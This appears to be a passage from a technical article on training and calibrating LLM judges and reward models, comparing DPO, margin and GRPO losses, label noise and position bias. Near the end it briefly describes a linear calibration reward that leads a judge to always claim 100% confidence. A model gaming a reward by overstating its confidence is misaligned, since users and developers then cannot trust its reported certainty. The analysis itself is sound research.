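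The DPO judge's confidence is easy to correct by multiplying its gap by β, which gives 0.85 and therefore 70%. The ideal hinge judge's confidence can't be recovered from its gaps, because its 51% and 99% pairs have the same gap. Real training stops early, so the gaps still contain some information about confidence. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) describes the usual remedy, John Platt's method of fitting a logistic regression to the finished classifier's scores.

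Allowing a judge to answer "tie" creates another problem. According to *Conditional Random Fields and Support Vector Machines* (2010), the standard multi-class hinge loss can fail to find the most common label when no label has more than half the probability. Suppose 40% of annotators choose A, 35% choose B and 25% choose a tie. If the loss uses only the strongest rival, giving A a lead of m lowers the loss by m on 40% of the labels but raises it by m on the other 60%, so the average loss is lower when A has no lead.

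The example changes when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. In CompassJudger-2's filtered data, the texts mostly argue for the answer they are labelled with, so even a judge trained with cross-entropy will be nearly certain when it reaches the verdict. It should instead argue for A in about 70% of its judgments, a rate that a developer can estimate by sampling ten of them. The mapping function probably affects such a judge's confidence less than the table suggests, though nobody has measured this.

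### Where the probability matters

Calibration matters when someone uses the probability itself, for instance to send doubtful verdicts to a human or to estimate a win rate by averaging. If one chat model would beat another 70% of the time on each of 100 prompts, calibrated probabilities average 70%, while a judge that scores that model 10 points higher every time gives an average of nearly 100%. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proves that the average of calibrated pairwise probabilities equals the true win rate, and suggests fitting the conversion from score gap to probability on a small labelled sample.

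Sood also shows that a judge's ties can indicate close calls. In a public dataset, GPT-4.1-nano scored answers and GPT-5 provided the reference scores. GPT-4.1-nano gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 23 of 49 comparisons. It tied in 12 of 14 comparisons between near-identical systems but in only 2 of 20 where one system was deliberately unhelpful. A small score gap can also indicate a close call, unless training with a large margin has widened it.

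If a judge that supplies training rewards is overconfident, it gives a full-sized reward for a slight preference, so the model being trained learns as much from a near-tie as from a clear win.

### How overconfident judges are

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 prompted models on 350 JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o was right on about half of them and had an ECE of 45 points, with confidence read from the logits of "A" and "B". Qwen3-235B-A22B, the most accurate model at 77%, had an ECE of 12 points for the confidence it stated in words. Some models scored far below 50%, which suggests that the test followed JudgeBench's usual rule of judging each pair in both orders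 and counting contradictory verdicts as wrong. If so, it compares confidence in one verdict with accuracy over two, and overstates the models' overconfidence.

Training a judge does not reliably improve its calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared three judges from the J1 family with prompted versions of the same models. On JudgeBench, the ECE of stated confidence rose with training from 0.188 to 0.263 for the 8B judge and barely changed for the two larger ones. On another set of questions with known answers, it fell from 0.131 to 0.074 for the 70B judge. A linear model that predicts from the judge's internal state whether the verdict is right did better on JudgeBench, with an ECE between 0.048 and 0.135. On the easier RewardBench, it underestimated how likely verdicts were to be right and did worse than stated confidence.

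*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B, from the model family behind the smaller CompassJudger-2. Gemini-2.5-Flash voted ten times on each of 1,000 pairs under randomly chosen personas, and the paper used the split of votes as the target. Confidence read directly from the judge's verdict logits had an ECE of 0.210. Dividing the logits by one fitted temperature lowered it to 0.153, and training the judge to state a probability, with a reward based on squared error, lowered it to 0.102. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the fitted temperature did slightly better than the training (0.083 against 0.088). Simulated personas may disagree less than people do, or in different ways.

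None of these teams compared the DPO, temperature and margin losses, so only the theory supports the claim that a margin loss makes a judge more overconfident.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a calibrated judge works as a reward. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. It reads a maths problem and one answer, and an added output layer gives the probability that the answer is correct, with no written reasoning. They ask the question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, average the two probabilities to get p, and apply Platt's correction:

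r = σ( a · log[p/(1 − p)] + b ).

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze them. For comparison, they put the same Qwen model through the same steps but read its probability from the ordinary logits of the option letters. For that judge, a was 0.718 and b was −0.799, which turns a raw 95% into 79%. With the added output layer, a was 1.036 and b was −0.556, so 95% became 92%.

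Each judge then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on maths.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | ECE on answers written during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | – |
| Random | 72.8 | – |
| Option letters, calibrated | 75.5 | 0.141 |
| Added output layer, calibrated | 76.8 | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | – |

The judge matched the answer key without access to it. It is unclear whether its better calibration helped, because its 1.3-point lead over the option-letter judge is within the noise of a single training run. Training compared answers in groups of eight, and Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of these groups the answers were all right or all wrong, which left little for a better judge to add.

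The calibration did not hold on hard problems or on code. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. On code, 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 were correct. Refitting a and b on 100 code examples lowered the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090. A developer who corrects a judge's confidence after training should therefore use labels from the kind of text the judge will evaluate.

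### Wrong labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in the UltraFeedback preference data and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. On a mislabelled pair, every loss pushes the judge towards the wrong verdict. If the judge favours the better answer with a gap of 2.94, cross-entropy and the hinge push against that preference about 17 times as hard as DPO and more than 7 times as hard as the temperature loss.

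The hinge's stopping point doesn't help on that pair. The pair's gap towards the label is −2.94, and the loss keeps increasing it until it reaches +10, when the judge is almost certain of the wrong answer. Stopping limits overtraining only on correctly labelled pairs. As those drop out, wrong labels make up more of the remaining learning signal. The next table gives their share of the total signal when 10% of labels are wrong and every pair has the same gap towards the truth.

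| Gap towards the truth | Cross-entropy | DPO, β = 0.1 | Temperature, τ = 5 | Margin, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2.94 | 68% | 13% | 17% | 10% |
| 12 | 99.99% | 27% | 55% | 100% |

The harm from a mislabelled pair depends on whether the model can fit it separately from similar pairs. If it can't, the correct labels on those similar pairs outweigh the wrong one, and any whose gap falls below 10 start to affect training again. If it can, the strong gradient from cross-entropy or the hinge helps it memorise the wrong label.

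There is also a theoretical case for the hinge. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) is a constant K. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε) · ℓ(Δ) + ε · ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(Δ) + εK.

If the loss on a label and the loss on the flipped label always add up to the same number, random flips only shrink the average loss and add a constant, so the best model stays the same. A hinge with γ = 10 meets this condition for gaps between −10 and 10, where the sum is always 20. DPO with β = 0.1 nearly meets it, since the sum rises only from 1.39 at a gap of zero to 1.41 at a gap of 3, while for cross-entropy it rises to 3.10. At CompassJudger-2's settings, the margin and DPO losses may therefore resist random label errors better than cross-entropy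 does. This is a conjecture, because no one has tested it on judges and real errors cluster on ambiguous prompts. The resistance also makes calibration worse. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows that scores trained with such losses indicate only whether the true probability is above or below 50%. The labels look the same whether 30% of people hold a minority opinion or 30% of labels are wrong, so a loss that is insensitive to random errors is also insensitive to real disagreement.

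The damage that wrong labels do to scalar reward models can be easy to miss. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in the training data of two Bradley-Terry models. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Its average score gap halved at 16% flipped labels, and the larger model's at 33%. Part of that decline is expected from a logistic loss, because noisier labels justify less confidence. The rankings also got worse. When Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the benefit shrank as more labels were flipped and vanished at 50%. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more harm than flipping the 30% with the largest, although a logistic loss pushes hardest on flipped easy pairs. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from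 84.3% to 75.7%.

Filtering a judge's training judgments removes some wrong labels. If the model that writes the judgments is right 99% of the time on a pair, the chance that at least one of eight judgments supports a wrong label is 8%. If it is right 90% of the time, the chance is 57%. Judgments that pass the filter with a wrong label argue for the wrong answer, so most of the harm probably comes from SFT on their bad reasoning, whichever mapping function the developer chooses.

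### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Another approach is to find the suspicious labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the observed label as

w · p⁺ + (1 − w) · p⁻,

where p⁺ is the model's probability that the label is right and p⁻ = 1 − p⁺. With w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, with w = 0.5 it has no effect, and with w = 0 it trains in the opposite direction. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights from the current gaps and updating the model.

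Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. With only one label per pair, the error rate in deciding whether that label was flipped is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true gap. This holds even if the true preference probabilities are known and flips are as common as correct labels. For the pair with a 70% majority, the minimum error rate is 30%, so reliably separating right from wrong labels on close calls requires more annotators.

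The experiment trained a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, some with flipped labels. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, averaged over three seeds. rDPO and cDPO adjust all pairs equally and were given the true flip rate, while PLC-DPO corrects pairs individually.

| Win rate (%) by share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
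|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The new method and PLC-DPO both maintained their win rates as labeling errors increased. The new method lowered the weight of only 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs, and also of 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Detecting flipped labels is therefore unlikely to fully explain its results, especially as both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Nobody has tried the new method on a judge's verdict token, where confident disagreement with a label may equally mean that the judge has a bias worth correcting.

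### Answer order

Many judges change their verdict when the two answers swap places. Suppose the gap in favour of the better answer is 2.94 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. The average of the two gaps, 0.97, is the part due to the answers themselves, and half the difference between them, 1.97, is the part due to their order. The verdict changes whenever the part due to order is larger.

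Making all gaps larger by the same factor doesn't change whether the answer part or the position part is larger. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a fitted temperature cut the average difference between Qwen's probabilities in the two orders from 0.34 to 0.20, but the share of consistent verdicts stayed at 65%. A required gap of 10 can help only if training enlarges the answer part more than the position part.

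The losses differ here when training includes both orders. In the example, cross-entropy pushes with strength 0.05 on the order the judge gets right and 0.73 on the other, which shrinks the position part. The hinge pushes on both with strength 1, which raises the answer part, but its two pushes on the position part cancel until the easier order passes 10. DPO's pushes on the position part, 0.043 and 0.052, nearly cancel too. If both orders pass 10, the answer part exceeds the position part by at least 10, and the verdict on that training pair is very stable. This stability may carry over to new pairs and may contribute to the margin version's RMB gain, but both are conjectures.

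There is better evidence for training on both orders than for using a large margin. Li and colleagues trained on both orders, and consistency rose to 83% with SFT and 90% with the squared-error reward, though their training also changed the target from a verdict to a probability. Averaging the two orders at test time also helps. Without it, Agnihotri and Kapoor's option-letter judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another. Averaging also exposes false certainty. A judge with gaps of 12 and −11 is almost sure of opposite answers in the two orders, so its average probability is 50%.

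### Checks during training

A developer can run five checks on held-out pairs at each checkpoint, measuring each gap after the judge's own reasoning, not after a judgment chosen because it supports the label.

| Check | Warning sign | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of gaps towards the label | A cluster far below zero | Wrong labels, or a systematic error in the judge |
| Share of pairs past γ | Near 0% or near 100% | A margin that never stops training, or one that leaves it little to do |
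| Probability on tokens that are no verdict | A rise during training | Likelihood displacement, and soon unreadable verdicts |
| Calibration error | Confidence grows faster than accuracy | A loss that keeps widening settled gaps |
| Verdicts that change after swapping | No fall as gaps grow | Larger gaps without less position bias |

A person needs to interpret the histogram. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes a cleaning method that treats the pairs with the smallest reward gaps as mislabelled. A strongly negative gap is good reason to recheck a label, but a gap near zero may just mean the pair is a close call. Deleting all such pairs would remove the examples that train a judge to have low confidence in close calls. For the third check, the developer should first combine the different spellings of each verdict.

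Calibration error alone is not enough, because a judge that gives every verdict the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, also reflects how well a judge separates sure verdicts from doubtful ones. On the pair with a 70% majority, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 and reporting 100% gives 0.30, where lower is better. Wrong labels distort both measures. If 10% of the held-out labels are wrong, a perfect judge that is always certain appears to be right 90% of the time and overconfident by 10 points. A few hundred carefully checked labels are therefore more useful here than thousands of noisy ones.

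## Reinforcement learning as an alternative to a fixed mapping

Developers trained many judges from 2025 and 2026 with reinforcement learning, most often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), instead of a separate loss at the verdict token. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, a program rewards each one that reaches the labelled verdict, and the algorithm compares the rewards within the group. Developers don't have to choose a β, τ or γ for the gap, but the comparison within the group still determines how strongly each pair affects training.

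### How GRPO trains a judge

Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of one pair and six reach the right verdict. The rewards are 1 for those six and 0 for the other two, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right judgment an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one an advantage of −1.73. A training step then raises the probability of every token in the right judgments and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on the change per step keeps the updates small, often together with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

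CompassJudger-2's loss starts from the same policy gradient, but it drops the terms for the reasoning tokens and averages over judgments that another model wrote. In the example, rejection sampling would keep the six right judgments and discard the two wrong ones. GRPO also learns from the wrong ones, giving each three times the weight of a right one. It trains the reasoning too, so if judgments that include an arithmetic check are right more often, the model becomes more likely to check the arithmetic.

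This matters most when the reasoning decides the verdict. Suppose a judge compares the same pair of answers many times and argues for the right one in 70% of its judgments, and its verdict always follows the argument with a gap above 10. In the filtered judgments, every gap exceeds CompassJudger-2's margin, so the margin loss is zero. GRPO still has a strong gradient on this pair because the verdicts differ.

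The credit is coarse because a token that names the deciding criterion gets the same advantage as a filler word. Hong and colleagues tested a finer method that uses annotators' written explanations of their preferences. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher receives the explanation, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. On subjective categories, these judges scored 2 to 9 points higher than judges trained with a GRPO variant. On objective categories, where correctness determines the preferred response, the GRPO variant remained competitive.

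### A margin times a learning signal

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, train judges that compare two programs and choose the one more likely to pass its tests. They show that four training methods share one form:

∇L = −ψ · ∇m.

Here m is a margin that grows as the judge favours the correct judgment, and ψ is the learning signal with respect to that margin.

| Method | Margin m | Learning signal ψ |
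|---|---|---|
| DPO | β times the gap between a right and a wrong judgment, relative to the reference model | 1 − q |
| KTO | β times one judgment's log-probability relative to the reference model, measured from a set point | λ · q(1 − q) |
| ORPO | log-odds of a right judgment minus those of a wrong one | λ · (1 − q) |
| GRPO | log[ p/(1 − p) ] | √(p(1 − p)) |

In the table, q = σ(m), λ is a constant weight, and p is the success rate, the chance that a new judgment reaches the right verdict. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single judgments marked good or bad rather than from pairs, and its margin changes sign for judgments marked bad. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to SFT, and the formula shows only that term. DPO's signal lacks the usual factor β because the margin already includes it.

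GRPO's signal follows from its advantages. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward in a large group is p and the standard deviation is s = √(p(1 − p)). A right judgment has an advantage of (1 − p)/s and a wrong one −p/s. Writing P(y) for the probability of a whole judgment y, the average update direction is

p · [(1 − p)/s] · E[ ∇log P(y) | right ] − (1 − p) · [p/s] · E[ ∇log P(y) | wrong ].

By the identity ∇P = P ∇log P, p · E[ ∇log P(y) | right ] equals ∇p. The matching term for wrong judgments, (1 − p) · E[ ∇log P(y) | wrong ], equals −∇p, because the two probabilities sum to 1. The update direction is therefore

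∇p · [(1 − p) + p]/s = ∇p/√(p(1 − p)).

Since m = log[p/(1 − p)], ∇p equals p(1 − p)∇m, which leaves √(p(1 − p)) · ∇m.

Maximising 2 · arcsin(√p) gives the same gradient. GRPO therefore also has a mapping function, applied to the success rate over many judgments instead of the gap at one verdict token. JURIST gives a wrong verdict a reward of 0.5 and a right one 1. This choice doesn't affect the result, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or scaling of two-valued rewards.

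The next table compares this signal with the fixed mappings at CompassJudger-2's settings. The comparison is exact for a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning, because p then equals σ(Δ).

| Success rate p | Cross-entropy | DPO, β = 0.1 | Temperature, τ = 5 | Margin, γ = 10 | GRPO, large group | GRPO, 16 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
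| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.078 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

For a group of G judgments, k of them right, the signal is √(k(G − k))/G, and the last column gives its average over the possible values of k. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the signal falls by a factor of 50 for cross-entropy, 5 for GRPO in a large group, and 1.3 for DPO.

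GRPO's signal also fades when the judge is nearly always wrong, whereas the signal from the fixed mappings stays at full strength or grows. This reduces the harm from wrong labels. If a judge picks the better answer 99% of the time and the label is wrong, its success rate by that label is 1%. Cross-entropy then pushes the judge towards the wrong verdict with strength 0.99, while GRPO with 16 judgments pushes with an average strength of 0.04. But GRPO also learns very little from correctly labelled pairs that the judge almost always gets wrong.

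Qin and colleagues use the common form to weight their training data. A problem gets more weight when its signal is large and its gradient improves the judge on a small set of newer, harder problems. This raised their GRPO judge's accuracy from 83.4% to 84.7%, averaged over ten test runs.

They also trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with each of the other three methods, without the weighting. On 131 programming problems, DPO and ORPO each reached 81.7% (107 problems) and KTO reached 83.2% (109 problems). The judge's choice could affect the result on only the 31 problems that had both passing and failing programs to choose between. The GRPO judge's score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across repeats, almost as large as the 1.5-point gap between KTO and the other two. GRPO's score cannot be ranked against these three because its judge started from a different model with 1.7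 billion parameters.

### J1: rewards for both answer orders

In *J1* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train judges with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters. They built 22,000 training pairs without human labels. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model altered the prompt and answered the new version, which gave a fluent but worse answer to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer had a wrong result.

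The judge gets a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. To reduce the effect of answer order, each training batch contains both orders of every pair, and the judge gets a consistency reward of 1 only when it is right in both. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other. Before GRPO's normalisation, the ordinary reward's gradient with respect to the log-odds of success is 2.3 times as large in the weaker order (0.21 against 0.09). With the consistency reward, it is 7 times as large (0.189 against 0.027), which concentrates training on the weaker order.

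The 70B judge still showed position bias, changing its verdict on 21.9% of pairs when the answers were swapped in a test with known correct answers. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore also trained judges that score one answer at a time, again using only pairwise labels. Training rewards both judgments if the better answer gets the higher score. The order of the answers cannot affect such a judge, but the judge can give both answers the same score, as the 70B version did on 13.7% of pairs. It still ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge got 61.2% right in both orders.

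J1 can also be compared with EvalPlanner, an earlier DPO-trained judge from an overlapping team. EvalPlanner was trained on the same kind of synthetic data, using two rounds of DPO on whole judgments.

| Average over five benchmarks (%) | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Instruct, before training | 48.3 | 64.3 |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| J1 (GRPO) | 61.9 | 75.0 |

The prompt probably does not explain the difference. EvalPlanner has the judge write a plan before evaluating, and J1 scored about the same with that prompt as with its own (62.1% against 61.8%). The 70B result is less certain, because the judge leads EvalPlanner by only 1.8 points and ordinary variation between training runs may be nearly that large. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of 0, the 8B judge's average fell by 1.4 points, even though GRPO's normalisation should completely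 cancel that change when rewards take only two values. EvalPlanner was also slightly ahead of the 70B judge on RewardBench.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same labels

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods more directly. One of its starting models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the smaller CompassJudger-2 was also built on. The researchers first used 707 judgments written by DeepSeek-R1 to teach each model to reason about a pair, then trained it on the HelpSteer2 preferences. For DPO, a second model wrote whichever judgment was missing for each pair, right or wrong, and the loss included an SFT term.

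| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| SFT on right judgments | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO with SFT term | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Moving from SFT to DPO brought a larger gain than moving from DPO to GRPO, which suggests that learning from wrong judgments matters more than sampling new ones during training. The exact figures are uncertain, however, because at least some rows are probably copying errors. Qwen's SFT scores match those of another algorithm, PPO, to the last digit in every category, and Llama's GRPO scores match those of a third algorithm in the same way.

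### When every judgment agrees

If the judgments in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes no gradient, although it takes as much computation to generate as any other. At a success rate of 99%, this happens to 85% of groups of 16.

Better judges waste more of their samples this way. Qin and colleagues had untrained Qwen3 models judge each training problem eight times. All eight outcomes were identical on 38% of easy problems for the 1.7B model, 64% for the 4B model and 70% for the 8B model. On medium and hard problems, the share levelled off at 43% to 45% from the 4B model upward.

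JURIST's training code gives such groups a constant advantage of ±0.1, presumably positive when all judgments are right and negative when all are wrong. This does little to improve the verdict. At a success rate of 99% with groups of 16, it adds only about 0.001 to the average learning signal, because it raises the probability of whatever the judge wrote, and nearly all the judgments it could have written were also right.

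Another remedy is to reward more than the verdict. A calibration reward, for example, also depends on the judge's stated confidence, so judgments that all reach the right verdict can receive different rewards, which gives the group a gradient again.

### How the size of the gap returns through the reward

Suppose, for example, that the judge states its confidence c with each verdict, and the reward includes a calibration term of −(1 − c)² for a right verdict and −c² for a wrong one. Four right judgments with confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% earn the same reward for accuracy, but their calibration terms are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01. After normalisation, the advantages are −1.50, −0.26, +0.62 and +1.14. Training now favours the more confident judgments, so it widens the gap on a pair that the judge already gets right.

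How far it widens the gap depends on the formula, much as it does with β or γ. If the four confidences were 97%, 98%, 98% and 99%, the advantages would still range from −1.57 to +1.22, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would be tiny. The push therefore does not fade as the judge approaches certainty, much like the push from the margin loss below γ. A developer who wants it to fade has to normalise the calibration term separately or not at all.

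The reward function also determines what confidence the judge learns to state. The squared-error reward is the negative Brier score, so its average is highest when the stated confidence matches the success rate. A linear reward of +c for a right verdict and −c for a wrong one averages 0.4c on verdicts that are right 70% of the time, so the judge does best by always stating 100%. Cross-entropy and hinge loss differ in the same way on a pair that annotators disagree on.

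Think-J includes a related term that compares the judge's stated strength of preference, from 1 to 3, with the annotators' rating. (The published formula rewards a larger error, presumably because of a missing minus sign.) Huang and colleagues kept the scale this short because models they trained tended to push scores to the extremes. With a weight of 0.2, the term raised a 32B judge's RewardBench score from 89.5% to 90.5% but lowered the 8B Llama judge's from 84.1% to 81.3%. At 0.5, both scores fell below 75%. Adding the size of a preference to the reward therefore introduces another setting to tune, and a badly chosen value can lower scores by far more than the differences between CompassJudger-2's three losses.

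### Cost, stability and data

Reinforcement learning needs only the pairs and their labels, while SFT and DPO need written judgments, usually from a teacher model, as *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* explains. A few written judgments still help. Think-J's GRPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 84.1% with 707 judgments from DeepSeek-R1 and 80.8% without them.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the judge has to write new judgments throughout training. JURIST's judge writes about 1,200 tokens per judgment, so a group of 16 takes roughly 19,000 tokens for one update on one pair. Qin and colleagues trained their 1.7B judge with GRPO on two GPUs, using one only for sampling, while the 14B judges needed only one GPU for DPO, KTO or ORPO. Producing a fixed set of filtered judgments also takes computation, but a developer can reuse the set to test many values of β or γ.

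GRPO can also be less stable. When Huang and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning instead of its short closing explanation, the GRPO judge's score fell from 84.1% to 78.7%, while the DPO judge's fell only from 83.2% to 81.4%. Removing a penalty for unreadable output lowered their 32B judge's score by 11 points, although Whitehouse and colleagues found no benefit from a format reward. A reward can also omit something important. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a chat model for English and eight Indian languages with rewards that did not require answers in the user's language. The model's share of English answers to Indian-language questions about a given text rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

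A fixed mapping avoids most of these problems, but it can only adjust the verdict on reasoning that someone else has selected. Developers can combine the two approaches by starting with SFT and continuing with GRPO, as JURIST does. The untrained 1.7B model chose a passing program on 79.9% of problems, SFT raised this to 82.4%, and GRPO without data weighting raised it to 83.2%. Most of the gain came from SFT, which takes less compute, and the 0.8 points added by GRPO are within the variation between repeats of the test.
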